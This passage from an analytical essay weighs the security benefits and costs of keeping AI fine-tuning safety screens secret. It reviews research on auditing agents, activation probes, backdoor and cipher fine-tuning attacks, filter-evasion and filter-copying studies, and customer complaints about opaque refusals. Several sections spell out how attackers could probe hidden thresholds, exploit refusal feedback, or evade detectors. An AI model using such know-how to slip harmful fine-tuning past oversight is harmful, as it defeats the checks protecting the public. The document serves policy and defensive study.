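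Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if the bank uses the same rule but keeps it secret. Applicants then have to guess the pass mark from the results of people they know. Suppose they guess 69. Everyone with a true score between 50 and 69 aims for 69, and the bank rejects all of them. People between 69 and 70 think they have already passed, so they do nothing, and the bank rejects them too. The guess was wrong by a single point, and every applicant between 50 and 70 has lost a loan that the bank wanted to make. (The scores are invented, but the effect is the one that Ghalme and colleagues describe.)

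They call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published

The bank makes an error when it rejects a good applicant or accepts a bad one. If the price of opacity is positive, the bank makes fewer errors by publishing its rules.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a rule must raise its error rate if secrecy changes the decision for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. Suppose the published rule misjudges 3% of applicants, and hiding it would change the decision for 10%. At most 3 of those 10 percentage points can be corrections, because the published rule made only that many mistakes. The other 7 or more must be correct decisions that became mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 4 points.

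They also ran the comparison on 20,222 records from Prosper, an online lending platform. They simulated applicants who could change six features of an application, such as the amount requested, and who learned the rule from varying numbers of past decisions. When applicants had seen few decisions, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the hidden rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under a published one. The increase in error was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions.

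Hiding a rule can also reduce its errors. Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which applicants' wrong guesses cancelled out the rule's own mistakes. Their main result is also about a firm that designs its rule for people who know it, then hides it. A firm that could predict exactly how people would guess could design a rule to suit those guesses. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues as the first to show that hiding a rule can increase its errors, so this is a possibility to check for in each case, not a general law.

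The direction of the changes may be the most important part of the theory for screening. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result depends on secrecy would pass under the published rule and fail under the hidden one. If their model is right, hiding a given screen's criteria may raise its detection rate or its false-positive rate, but can't lower either. Secrecy can therefore stop some attackers even when the price of opacity is positive.

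The imaginary service from earlier receives 10,000 jobs a month, of which 20 are malicious. Suppose hiding the criteria stops 5 more malicious jobs but causes the screen to refuse 100 more legitimate ones. The number of errors rises by 95, so the price of opacity is positive, at just under 1 percentage point. But this measure counts both types of error equally, so the provider should still prefer secrecy if it thinks one successful attack does more harm than 20 mistaken refusals.

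Secrecy helps less if attackers learn the rules better than everyone else does. Ghalme and colleagues found that loan applicants with few connections suffered most from secrecy, because they had few past decisions to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues on how unequal access to such examples leads to unfair results. On a fine-tuning service, secrecy could mostly stop small companies with one dataset and little time, because an attacker who has submitted dozens of files may know the rules best.

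Ghalme and colleagues also assume that a firm such as the bank has already set a stricter threshold to allow for gaming. None of the documents from the four companies compared earlier suggests that they do this. If a provider has tuned its screen only on ordinary uploads, publishing the threshold could let through attackers whom a better-designed published rule would have stopped.

### What a hidden threshold costs an attacker

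The loan applicants had to learn from whatever decisions they happened to see. An attacker who probes a screen can choose what to submit, and so learns much faster.

Suppose a screen gives every file a score from 0 to 1 and refuses those above a secret threshold, and the attacker can prepare a file with any score. Each answer can halve the range in which the threshold might lie. The range is 1/64, or about 0.016, after six answers and 1/128, or about 0.008, after seven. Locating the threshold to within 0.01 therefore takes seven answers, and publishing the threshold would save the attacker those seven attempts.

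Whether seven attempts are a serious obstacle depends on the consequences of each one. Azure doesn't charge for a rejected file, but a ban is more serious. If each attempt carries a 20% chance of a ban, 21% of accounts (0.8^7) would survive all seven.

| Chance of a ban at each attempt | Accounts that survive seven attempts | Average number of bans in seven attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
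| 5% | 70% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 3.5 |

The last column matters because an attacker who loses an account keeps what it has taught them and can carry on with another. At a 20% risk, an attacker loses an average of 1.4 accounts finding the threshold. Those are easy to replace if a new account needs only an email address, but requiring a verified company and a payment history could be enough to make most attackers give up. The provider's identity checks would then provide most of the protection, and the secret threshold would help by making attackers lose accounts and face those checks again.

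Telling attackers which categories they failed can help them more than publishing the thresholds. An attacker who had to find the thresholds for all 13 of OpenAI's post-training categories separately, at seven jobs each, would need 91 jobs. If each refusal lists the failed categories, one job can ideally test all 13 thresholds at once, so seven jobs are enough. That feedback would eliminate 84 jobs, and publishing the thresholds as well would eliminate only the last seven.

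All of these figures overstate the attacker's ability, because they depend on someone outside the company being able to prepare a file or a model with a chosen score, which is hard without the classifier. Random variation in the scores would also slow the search. If each answer had a 10% chance of being misleading, all seven would be right only 48% of the time. On the other hand, few attackers need to know a threshold to within 0.01, and a single acceptance may give them enough information. Experiments are needed to determine which of these effects is larger in practice.

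Theory suggests that a provider should consider the parts of a screen together when deciding what to publish. Knowing the threshold is of little use to an attacker who can't measure scores, and an attacker who has the classifier but not the threshold must still make a few risky attempts. An attacker with both doesn't need to probe the screen at all, so publishing the threshold gives away more if the provider has already released its classifier.

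Hiding a threshold also helps only against files that score near it. If a classifier gives a malicious file a score of 0.02, the file passes whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.7, and whether or not the attacker knows which. Hiding which kinds of file the classifier misses would be useful in that case, but a provider can't do so if outside researchers have already published them or if the provider hasn't discovered them yet.

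## Tests of how much knowledge of a screen helps an attacker

The estimate that hiding the threshold adds about seven attempts for an attacker depends on idealised assumptions, so it needs checking against experiments. Most published experiments don't directly measure the effect of secrecy, because researchers usually run attacks against a detector and count how many it catches without varying what the attackers know. These studies are still useful, because if a screen already misses most attacks by people who know nothing about it, secrecy can't be protecting much.

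### An auditor that its attackers knew nothing about

Egler and colleagues gave their auditing agent the customer's training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model, all of which a provider would have. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no special training. It could read single examples, request a summary of the whole file, query both models side by side and run short programs. It could also test the models on a standard set of 330 harmful prompts, either as written or adapted to what it suspected about the fine-tuning job.

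The eight attacks came from six families in the research literature. Some trained models to misbehave only when given a secret trigger, some trained them to communicate in code, and others made them broadly harmful by training them on one narrow kind of bad example. The five legitimate jobs were also hard to judge. One taught a model Kashmiri, another used questions about proteins and disease, and a third contained insecure computer code written for teaching. The other two used general collections of questions and answers.

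The study ran over 1,400 audits with different sets of tools. The table shows how the agent's detection rate depended on its access.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
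| File, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, questions, adapted test and summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and short programs | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The last two rows show that the 56.2% figure is fragile. Taking away the agent's ability to run programs cut the detection rate to 4.2% at the 1% setting but barely changed it at the 5% setting. A single false alarm decides the result at the 1% setting, so the 5% column is probably a better guide. It suggests that a well-equipped agent catches a little under 60% of these attacks.

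A second agent that reviewed ten separate audits and then investigated further caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120.

Egler and colleagues copied all eight attacks from earlier papers, and none of the attackers knew about the auditing agent because it didn't exist yet. They also tried to distract the agent themselves and failed, but they give no success rate and warn that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The 56.2% figure therefore describes attackers who didn't know about the agent. Informed attackers should do at least as well, since they could use the same eight attacks and would know which ones the agent caught least often.

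Egler and colleagues published the agent's code and instructions, so a future study could measure how much knowing them helps an attacker. They kept the instructions general and avoided hints about particular attacks, hoping that the agent would also detect new ones. This follows the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle, although nobody has yet shown that the agent can detect attacks by someone who has read the instructions.

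### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced CIFR, a benchmark that tests whether a defence can spot harmful requests written in cipher. It includes seven malicious fine-tuned models, each trained with a different cipher, and a set of legitimate ones for measuring false alarms. The researchers compared several defences, including a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its words.

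The probe caught between 96.8% and 100% of the harmful requests for each code, including codes absent from its training data. OpenAI's public moderation classifier caught 0.2% for one code and none for the other six. A Claude model instructed to look for coded text caught all of them for five codes, but only 80.7% and 45.8% for the other two.

OpenAI has documented its moderation classifier more fully than any other part of its screening. The classifier missed nearly all the coded requests in this benchmark, and it would have missed them even if OpenAI had never published a definition. This supports the point that keeping a threshold secret is useless when a malicious file scores far below it. The result applies only to coded text, and the benchmark tested the classifier alone, not OpenAI's whole process.

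CIFR varied how much the defender knew about the attacks, but not how much the attackers knew about the defence. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on coded requests, and adding examples from one family of codes greatly improved it. The researchers note that they did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of similar detectors for chat models, also excludes such attackers and describes them as a stronger threat.

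*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tested two attacks that adapted to the defence. The defence compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning to detect small amounts of harmful training data. Parekh measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

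*CANARY* claims in its summary a score of 1.000 across four models when 1% of the training data was harmful, but the 1% tests used only the smallest model. When Parekh ran the method on all four with 5% harmful data, three scored at least 0.95. The largest model had about 2 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial model is likely to have. *CANARY* also claims full robustness to both adaptive attacks, but it is a preprint by one author, who also chose the attacks, so this claim needs independent testing.

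Anyone with an account could run the published auditing agent on their own fine-tuning job, because customers have the training file and can question the fine-tuned model once the service releases it. A probe, however, needs the model's internal activity, which providers of closed models don't share. With the probe's design, attackers could practise on an open-weight model, but they couldn't be sure that the results would carry over to the closed model.

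### Attackers who know part of the detector

Several other studies from 2026 include attackers with different amounts of knowledge. None of them tests a commercial fine-tuning screen.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports a test of a detector for chat models. An attack that took no account of the detector succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests against one model and 94% against another, and the detector flagged none of them. Disclosure could therefore have raised the success rates by at most 2 and 6 percentage points, respectively. However, the attackers had inside access to the chat model, which customers of a closed model don't have.

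*SpecGuard* (2026) shows that having part of a detector can help an attacker more than knowing how it works. Its detector looks for secret triggers while a model is in use. An attacker who knew only the principle behind the detector could reduce detection, but lost most of the attack's effect. Another attacker had the exact component that the detector relied on. In one setting, this attacker kept a success rate of 92% while the detector's AUROC fell to 0.557, little better than guessing. Even this attacker lost a lot of success when trying to suppress detection more strongly. The comparable attackers on a fine-tuning service would be one who had read a description of the classifier and one who had a copy of it.

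In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested an attacker with knowledge between these two levels. Their method audits fine-tuned models for a hidden bias, such as a habit of mentioning a particular place in one kind of answer. It compares the answers of the original and tuned models and needs no access to their internals. In an extra test with 12 models, the attacker knew about the detector but not its final decision rule. All 12 attacks became weaker, and the detector still detected seven.

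Sun and colleagues warn that this does not prove their detector resists informed attackers. The sample also included only 12 models. If these were a random sample of such attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 85%.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies groups of participants who train a model together and check one another's contributions, comes closest to testing disclosure directly. It tests the same screen against an ordinary attacker and one who knew everything about one of the screen's tests, including the exact inputs the other participants would use. The screen ejected both attackers in the fifth round. The informed attacker's preparation later weakened the test they knew about, but a second test, which they had not prepared for, still rejected the contribution.

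This result suggests that a provider with several independent checks can tolerate one of them becoming public. It isn't strong evidence, because the researchers ran the comparison only once. It also doesn't show how much a company's documentation would help an attacker, since knowing the exact test inputs is like having the hidden prompts of a post-training evaluation, which no provider publishes.

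In both *SpecGuard* and *Localize-and-Detect*, attackers who tried to avoid detection often ended up with a less harmful model. Counting only the jobs that pass a screen would therefore overstate how much knowing about the screen helps attackers.

### Two scales of access

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes more precisely what attackers can learn from a service. The study, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, examined chat systems that combine a model with one filter on users' requests and another on the model's answers. The researchers placed attackers on two scales.

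The first scale, separability, measures whether an attacker can test the parts of a defence one at a time. The table adds a fine-tuning equivalent for each level.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Equivalent for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inseparable | See only that the system refused | A rejection that doesn't reveal whether the file or the finished model failed |
| Semi-separable | See which part refused | A rejection that names the stage |
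| Separable | Submit material to one part alone | Free access to the classifier that screens files |

The second scale, opacity, measures how much of each part an attacker can see. A "black-box" attacker sees only whether a part accepts or refuses, while a "white-box" attacker has the part's weights and can examine how it reaches a decision. Systems that also report numerical scores fall in between.

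By this measure, Microsoft's fine-tuning service is semi-separable, because customers learn whether a job failed before or after training. OpenAI's service is at least semi-separable, and would be partly separable if its public moderation classifier still screens files. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the measurements a service reports to customers during training can leak useful information.

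Most published documents don't change an attacker's position on either scale, because a list of categories, a definition or a pass threshold doesn't let anyone test one part of the screen separately or look inside it. Of the disclosures a provider might make, only the most revealing, access to the classifiers themselves, clearly changes that position.

McKenzie and colleagues' attack succeeded 71% of the time when they could see which component had refused, and 33% of the time when they developed it mainly on a substitute for the target.

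The difference of 38 percentage points doesn't measure the value of published documents, because the stronger attack learned from the system's responses and neither attack had documents that the other lacked. The two attacks also used different methods, and the stronger one took 507 hours on high-end graphics processors while the weaker one took 15. These differences probably exaggerate the effect of access. However, the researchers saved time on the weaker attack by checking candidate attacks against individual parts of the target. An attacker who couldn't do this might have done worse than 33%, so the shortcut may have made the gap too small.

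The experiment also tested a chat system, where an attacker can send thousands of requests quickly. The researchers set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which they acknowledge is too strict for most real services. More lenient filters might have been easier to evade at both levels of access.

They recommend making every refusal look the same, whichever part caused it, and removing differences in response time that could reveal the cause. They also recommend restricting access to the filters and anything closely related to them, including access through open-weight releases and public moderation services. They suggest building filters from private data or private models, so that the filters differ from the substitutes an attacker could practise on. They don't recommend hiding categories or definitions.

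Some of this advice would be harder for fine-tuning services to follow than for chat systems. A chat system can quickly run a request through every filter, even after the first has refused it. To hide which stage rejected a fine-tuning job, a provider would have to train a model on a file it had already rejected, or at least wait as long as training would have taken. Customers would also lose the feedback that helps them repair a file. If OpenAI's private screen resembles its public moderation classifier, that classifier is the kind of public tool that McKenzie and colleagues warn about.

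### Evasion and copying from the outside

In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that attackers can in principle evade any check that judges examples one at a time, and they did so against OpenAI's service without the company's help. Keeping categories or thresholds secret can't remove this limit, because it applies to every check of this type. A provider could respond by switching to checks that consider a job as a whole, like the auditing agent, which the limit doesn't cover.

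Yao, Xia and colleagues copied the decisions of the safety filters on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85, with a reported agreement of over 0.92 (*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, 2025).

The figure of 0.92 measures how well the copies' answers matched the originals' when Yao and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. In a separate test, the copies correctly classified 84% to 90% of prompts as harmless or malicious and missed between 15% and 27% of the malicious ones. Neither test directly measures how often a copy and its original would block the same prompt.

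The $85 covers only the fees for the commercial systems, not the researchers' own computers. It would also buy less on a fine-tuning service, where it wouldn't have paid for one average job in the study by Egler and colleagues. Copying a training-data screen could still be cheap if the provider doesn't charge for rejected files. Yao and colleagues recommend that companies watch for customers who seem to be probing, give them less informative responses and change the filters' rules over time. Like the advice from FAR.AI, these measures limit what attackers can learn by using a system.

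### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied access to a screen's documentation while keeping everything else the same. The existing studies also change the attacker's method, feedback or computing budget, or they give the attacker parts of the detector that no company would put in a customer guide.

A suitable experiment would use one screen, unchanged throughout. The organisers would recruit testers with similar skills and randomly choose which of them receive the screen's documentation. Every tester would have the same budget, time and number of accounts. The organisers would then record how often each group succeeded and how much money, time and how many attempts each success took. They need both measures because publication might only reduce the number of attempts attackers need, without making them succeed more often.

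The experiment should vary the feedback as well as the documents. Four groups would be enough:

| | Refusals give no reason | Refusals name the stage and category |
|---|---|---|
| **No documentation** | Group A | Group B |
| **Full documentation** | Group C | Group D |

The difference between C and A would show how much publication helps attackers when the service reveals little, and the difference between D and B would show how much it helps when customers already get detailed feedback. If D did no better than B but C did much better than A, a provider could safely publish its criteria only if it already gave detailed refusals, in which case most of the harm would come from the feedback.

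The number of testers could be a serious obstacle. A common standard in statistics is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and to demand an 80% chance of noticing one that is. The approximate number of testers needed in each group is then:

testers per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the documents and p₂ is the rate with them. A study would have to be very large to detect the effect in the earlier example, where publishing a threshold raised an attacker's success rate from 40% to 45%.

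| Success rate without documents | Success rate with documents | Testers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | About 1,530 |
| 40% | 50% | About 385 |
| 40% | 60% | About 95 |

A study with 20 people in each group could therefore find no significant difference even if publication helped attackers considerably. AI agents could replace some of the human testers. Copies of one agent would have the same skills, and the organisers could include the documents in the instructions for half of them. The result would apply to attackers who use such agents, but might not hold for experienced people.

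An attack should count as successful only if the job passed the screen and the finished model had the forbidden ability, since attackers may have to weaken a model to hide the ability. The organisers could choose a harmless ability as a stand-in, such as revealing a made-up secret, and adjust the screen to look for that. To measure the benefit of publication as well as the harm, they could also ask a separate group of honest researchers to find and report faults, again giving the documents to half of them at random.

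Outsiders would struggle to run the experiment on a commercial service, because they can't keep the screen from changing, control the messages it sends or stop the provider from closing testers' accounts. They could build a substitute from open-weight models, but the results might not apply to a company's private classifiers. A provider could run the experiment on a sealed copy of its own screen, perhaps with government testers who already have privileged access.

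## What secrecy costs customers, researchers and the public

Nobody has measured how much secrecy about fine-tuning screens hinders attackers or harms everyone else. The evidence of harm comes mostly from complaints on support forums and remarks in research papers. Customers whose files pass have no reason to post, so these reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Many of the threads also have few replies and views. The *fine tuning problems* thread list on OpenAI's forum shows one reply and 116 views for *Fine-tuning blocked*, and one reply and 149 views for *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*.

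### Customers who can't repair their files

In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a longer thread on the same forum, an academic describes trying to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, using examples that contained some crude language. OpenAI's service rejected the file, although it had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5. The support team suggested removing the problem examples and checking the data with the public moderation classifier. But the service hadn't identified any examples when it rejected the file, and the academic said that dropping a lot of data would leave a model that was no longer comparable.

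The academic then tried SemEval 2018, a public collection of tweets for testing whether a model can detect a writer's stance, and the service rejected that too. This rejection is more useful evidence than most complaints because anyone can inspect the data. But some of the tweets are offensive, so the rejection may not have been a mistake.

Other customers in the thread had followed the advice about the public classifier. One removed the 17 of 900 examples that it flagged, and the service still rejected the rest. Another had files accepted even though they contained examples the classifier had flagged. *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* describes the same mismatch. Cohen (2024), an Azure customer whose data included dialogue from films and television, also reports it in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. Microsoft named violence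 as the problem in its message to Cohen but left the list of offending lines blank.

These customers mostly lose data and time. In another post, called *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer described cutting a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before the service accepted it. Some of the deleted lines were removed because they mentioned politics. Politics comes up repeatedly in the complaints, and someone else reported trouble with election campaign emails. Such text might fall under "propaganda", one of the four categories that OpenAI applies after training but barely defines. It is unknown whether the training-data screen also uses that category.

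Some customers report inconsistent verdicts. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer describes running two jobs at the same time on the same data, with one small difference in formatting. The service blocked one job and let the other finish. The update mentioned in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* was meant to stop such inconsistencies, which suggests that the fault was in OpenAI's check, not the customer's data.

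Customers can't always tell whether a safety check has malfunctioned or rejected their job. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, the post-training evaluation stopped with an "internal error", and the customer asked whether the dataset was to blame. Several people in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* got errors that mentioned categories such as hate, and one said their data had nothing to do with those topics. A customer in this position could spend days repairing a dataset that was already fine. Publishing the criteria would help them rule out some causes, but the check could still be unreliable.

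### A reason for vague messages

OpenAI's guides don't explain why the company withholds details, but an employee gave a reason on the forum. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, the user wguo6358 complained that the service kept rejecting pictures of industrial settings. The employee replied that OpenAI was making its error messages more specific but had "kept them intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse".

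The employee then looked up the job and listed 12 examples to check. The pictures contained human faces, which OpenAI's published policy forbids. The rule was already public, but this customer didn't know which pictures broke it.

Many of the customers who complain are likewise asking for feedback on their own files, which a provider could give without publishing anything. But FAR.AI's experiments suggest that detailed feedback is also what helps attackers most. A provider that wanted to help customers at the least risk might therefore publish its definitions and have staff provide the line numbers on request, as happened here. An attacker could make the same request, but would have to draw a person's attention to the account and the file. The drawback is that staff cost money, and posts on OpenAI's forum suggest that customers already wait a long time for their help.

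The same employee said future messages would give reasons for skipping images, but wouldn't identify the skipped images unless the problem was serious enough to block the whole file. For text files, the messages customers quoted in the second half of 2025 still gave two possible causes and no line numbers.

### Researchers who can't interpret a refusal

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) contains an accidental comparison of two companies' screens. The researchers prepared data from ten scenarios to train models to copy people's judgments about when to make an exception to a rule. Google's service accepted all ten for Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's accepted only four or five (the paper gives both figures), even though the researchers had limited each file to 50 responses to reduce the risk of rejection. They guessed that OpenAI had refused a scenario about a traffic violation because it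 involved physical danger.

Because the data was harmless, the comparison only covers false positives and can't show whether OpenAI's screen was stricter on harmful data, and therefore safer. Google's screen might have been better at recognising harmless data, or it might have been lax enough to accept harmful data too. Google might even have had no screen at that stage. The researchers had no published detection rates to settle the matter, and they couldn't report which examples had caused the refusals because OpenAI hadn't told them.

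*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) shows how indirect the evidence of safeguards can be. While its researchers were training GPT-4o mini on two public datasets of ordinary instructions, OpenAI emailed to warn them that it had flagged their account for "Political Campaigning". They took the email as an encouraging sign that the fine-tuning service had safeguards. They may well have been right, but the email also appears to have been a false alarm, and they had no way to find out what had triggered it.

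Unannounced changes to screening make results hard to repeat. In March 2025, an Azure customer asked whether the threshold for detecting CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software, had changed that month (Lin, 2025, *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*). A support moderator working for Microsoft answered that OpenAI had "likely" updated its policies. Outside researchers have little chance of knowing about such changes if Microsoft's own support staff have to guess.

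Unannounced changes to screening hinder safety research as well as inconveniencing customers. If somebody repeats one of the eight attacks that Egler and colleagues got past OpenAI's checks in 2025, and the service now refuses it, they can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the weakness, lowered a threshold for unrelated reasons or introduced a fault that blocks harmless files too. A dated notice that the screen had changed would at least warn researchers not to compare results from before and after, without revealing any of the criteria.

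Researchers can try to measure a screen from outside, but to show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%, they would have to submit about 300 legitimate jobs and have none refused. Fine-tuning on the cheaper of the two datasets in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cost $17.42 per model, so 300 completed jobs of that size would cost about $5,200, and the result would cover only one screen at one moment. OpenAI's self-serve platform will stop accepting new jobs in January 2027, which will make even this test impossible there. After that, the company's own records will be the only way to learn more about how well that screen worked.

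### Buyers and the public

A company choosing between fine-tuning services has even less information, because it seldom runs experiments before it buys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and that there is limited evidence of how well safeguards work in real use.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what each disclosed about its main model. Eight listed the protections they had added after the model's initial training. Only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evaluations of how well those protections worked, and none released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. The index doesn't cover fine-tuning screens, so it shows only that companies commonly list safeguards without publishing how well they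 work.

Secrecy can also hide a bad screen. A company can say that publishing details would help attackers whether its screen catches most malicious jobs or almost none. A company with a bad screen has an extra reason to say this, since publication would be embarrassing. If both kinds of company are equally likely to keep the details secret, a buyer can't tell from the secrecy how well a screen works.

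Competition may not lead providers to publish their detection rates. In some markets, the company with the best product publishes its figures, the next best follows, and customers soon assume the worst about any company that hasn't. But most of the benefit of a high detection rate goes to people other than the customer. A customer notices when a service wrongly refuses its file, but if the service trains a dangerous model for somebody else, the harm falls on the public. Customers therefore have good reason to prefer a lenient screen, and a provider competing for them may be tempted to offer one. If it also keeps its detection rate secret, the public can't tell whether it has.

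### Publishing results without criteria

Someone could accept all of this and still object to publishing the criteria, arguing that accountability depends only on how well a screen works. A provider could publish its detection and false-positive rates and keep its definitions, thresholds and classifiers secret.

Take the imaginary service with 10,000 jobs again, this time with 10 malicious ones. A screen that performed as well as the auditing agent (56.2% detection at a 1% false-positive rate) would catch about 6 of them and flag about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate jobs. The share of flags that are correct is then:

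correct flags ÷ all flags = 5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 5%

The table compares this screen with a much weaker one and with a lottery that refuses one job in every 100 at random. (The weaker screen is invented.)

| | Malicious jobs caught, out of 10 | Legitimate jobs flagged | All jobs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.2% detection, 1% false positives | 5.6 | 99.9 | 105.5 | 5.3% |
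| 5% detection, 1% false positives | 0.5 | 99.9 | 100.4 | 0.5% |
| Lottery | 0.1 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1% |

From outside, the three services look almost the same. Each refuses between 100 and 106 jobs, nearly all of them from legitimate customers. An outsider couldn't tell from the number of complaints or refusals that one screen catches most attackers and another refuses jobs at random. A published list of categories wouldn't help either, since all three services could publish the same list. Publishing the two error rates would show the difference without revealing which subjects a screen looks for or where its thresholds are.

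It matters which results a provider publishes. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many attackers a service attracts, not just on how good the screen is. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, 36% of the same screen's flags would be correct instead of 5%. A provider also can't calculate its detection rate from customers' jobs, because it doesn't know how many malicious ones it missed. It has to submit test jobs it knows are malicious and count how many the screen catches.

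A provider can make its screen look better by choosing easy test jobs. The auditing agent's 56.2% came from deliberately hard cases, so a company that tested an inferior screen on obvious examples could easily report 95%. Published rates are comparable only if the services use the same test, or at least describe their tests in detail. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on documenting AI systems, similarly recommends that companies publish their evaluation methods but share filter thresholds and test prompts only through trusted channels. Somebody independent would also have to check the figures, because a company could make them up.

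Publishing error rates carries some risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, points out that documentation which helps well-meaning people find well-protected models also helps offenders find vulnerable ones. Similarly, a table of detection rates would show attackers which service is weakest. How much this matters depends on what they could find out without the table. Where services don't charge for rejected files, an attacker can try several cheaply, and the table would save only a few attempts. It would be more useful to an attacker who could make only one attempt.

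Publication would also put pressure on the weakest service to improve. A sensible precaution would be to show each provider its result privately and give it a few months to improve before publishing. But a provider that expected to do badly would probably refuse to take part unless a regulator or its customers insisted.

### What error rates leave out

A false-positive rate counts only the refusals that are mistakes under the provider's own rules. In the thread about industrial pictures, one customer put the rate at about 100 images in 22,000, or 0.5%, while another put it at almost 80%. The estimates may differ partly because the customers disagree about what counts as a mistake. Under OpenAI's rules, it is correct to refuse a picture with a face in it. A customer who wants to train a model to tell happy faces from sad ones may think the rule is wrong, but those refusals won't count as false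 positives, however many there are. The provider has to publish a rule like this before people can argue about whether it is fair.

An average can also hide a group of customers who are wrongly refused much more often than the rest. Suppose that 200 of the 9,990 legitimate jobs involve political text, and that 60 of the 100 false alarms fall on them. The service could truthfully publish a false-positive rate of 1%, while its screen refused 30% of the political jobs and only 0.4% of the others. (These figures are invented too, but the complaints about political data make the pattern worth looking for.) Publishing a separate rate for each subject would reveal the difference, but it would also give attackers a hint about where the screen is strict and where it may be lax. This is less of a concern for false-positive rates than for detection rates, because a low false-positive rate on a subject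 may mean that the screen is either lax or accurate there.

Error rates also don't show whether a customer can contest a refusal. OpenAI has a simple procedure for this in its Playground, a web page where customers try out models. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* says the moderation system sometimes flags safe answers and tells users to click a thumbs-down icon when it does. Customers who want to contest a fine-tuning refusal describe writing to the support team and waiting. One person in the thread about political discourse had asked OpenAI to exempt a dataset and had heard nothing after almost three weeks. A later post says that neither of two teams had replied after a month.

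Customers who spend more don't seem to get quicker answers. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 claimed to have spent about $35,000 with OpenAI in a year. The service had failed a $500 job for "harassment", although the training material was for a specialised programming language and, according to the customer, didn't contain a single negative word. An automated support agent explained that OpenAI hadn't charged for the failed job, which left open whether the refusal was right. On Azure, Ayala asked whether the training check could be adjusted, and the public thread shows no answer.

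A provider could publish how many refusals customers contest, how many it reverses and how long reviews take, again without revealing any criteria. The number of reversals would also provide some evidence about false positives on real jobs, but it would undercount them because many customers give up, delete the examples they suspect or move to another service without asking for a review.

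## What happened when other screening systems published their rules

Nobody has run a controlled test of how publication affects a fine-tuning screen, but other screening systems have been more open. Facebook published most of its moderation rules, and a list it had kept secret later leaked. Twitter released part of its code, the SpamAssassin email filter has always had public rules, and biosecurity researchers told selected people about a weakness in DNA screening. None of these cases seems to have produced a before-and-after measurement of evasion, but they show what the owners feared and what outsiders did with the information.

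### Facebook's moderation guidelines

In May 2017, the Guardian obtained thousands of pages of rules that Facebook's moderators used and published parts of them. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, responded that the company kept some of its methods private to discourage people from finding "workarounds", as Segarra (2017) reported in *‘We Get Things Wrong.’* Eleven months later, Facebook published the guidelines itself.

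Facebook's 2018 document ran to 27 pages and defined more than 20 kinds of offence, often in great detail. It distinguished a "mass murderer", who had killed four people, from a "serial murderer", who had killed two or three and whose admirers had slightly more freedom to defend him. Lapowsky and Levy (2018) reported in *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post* that the document contained almost everything moderators worked from, omitting only details on subjects such as terrorism that might help people avoid detection.

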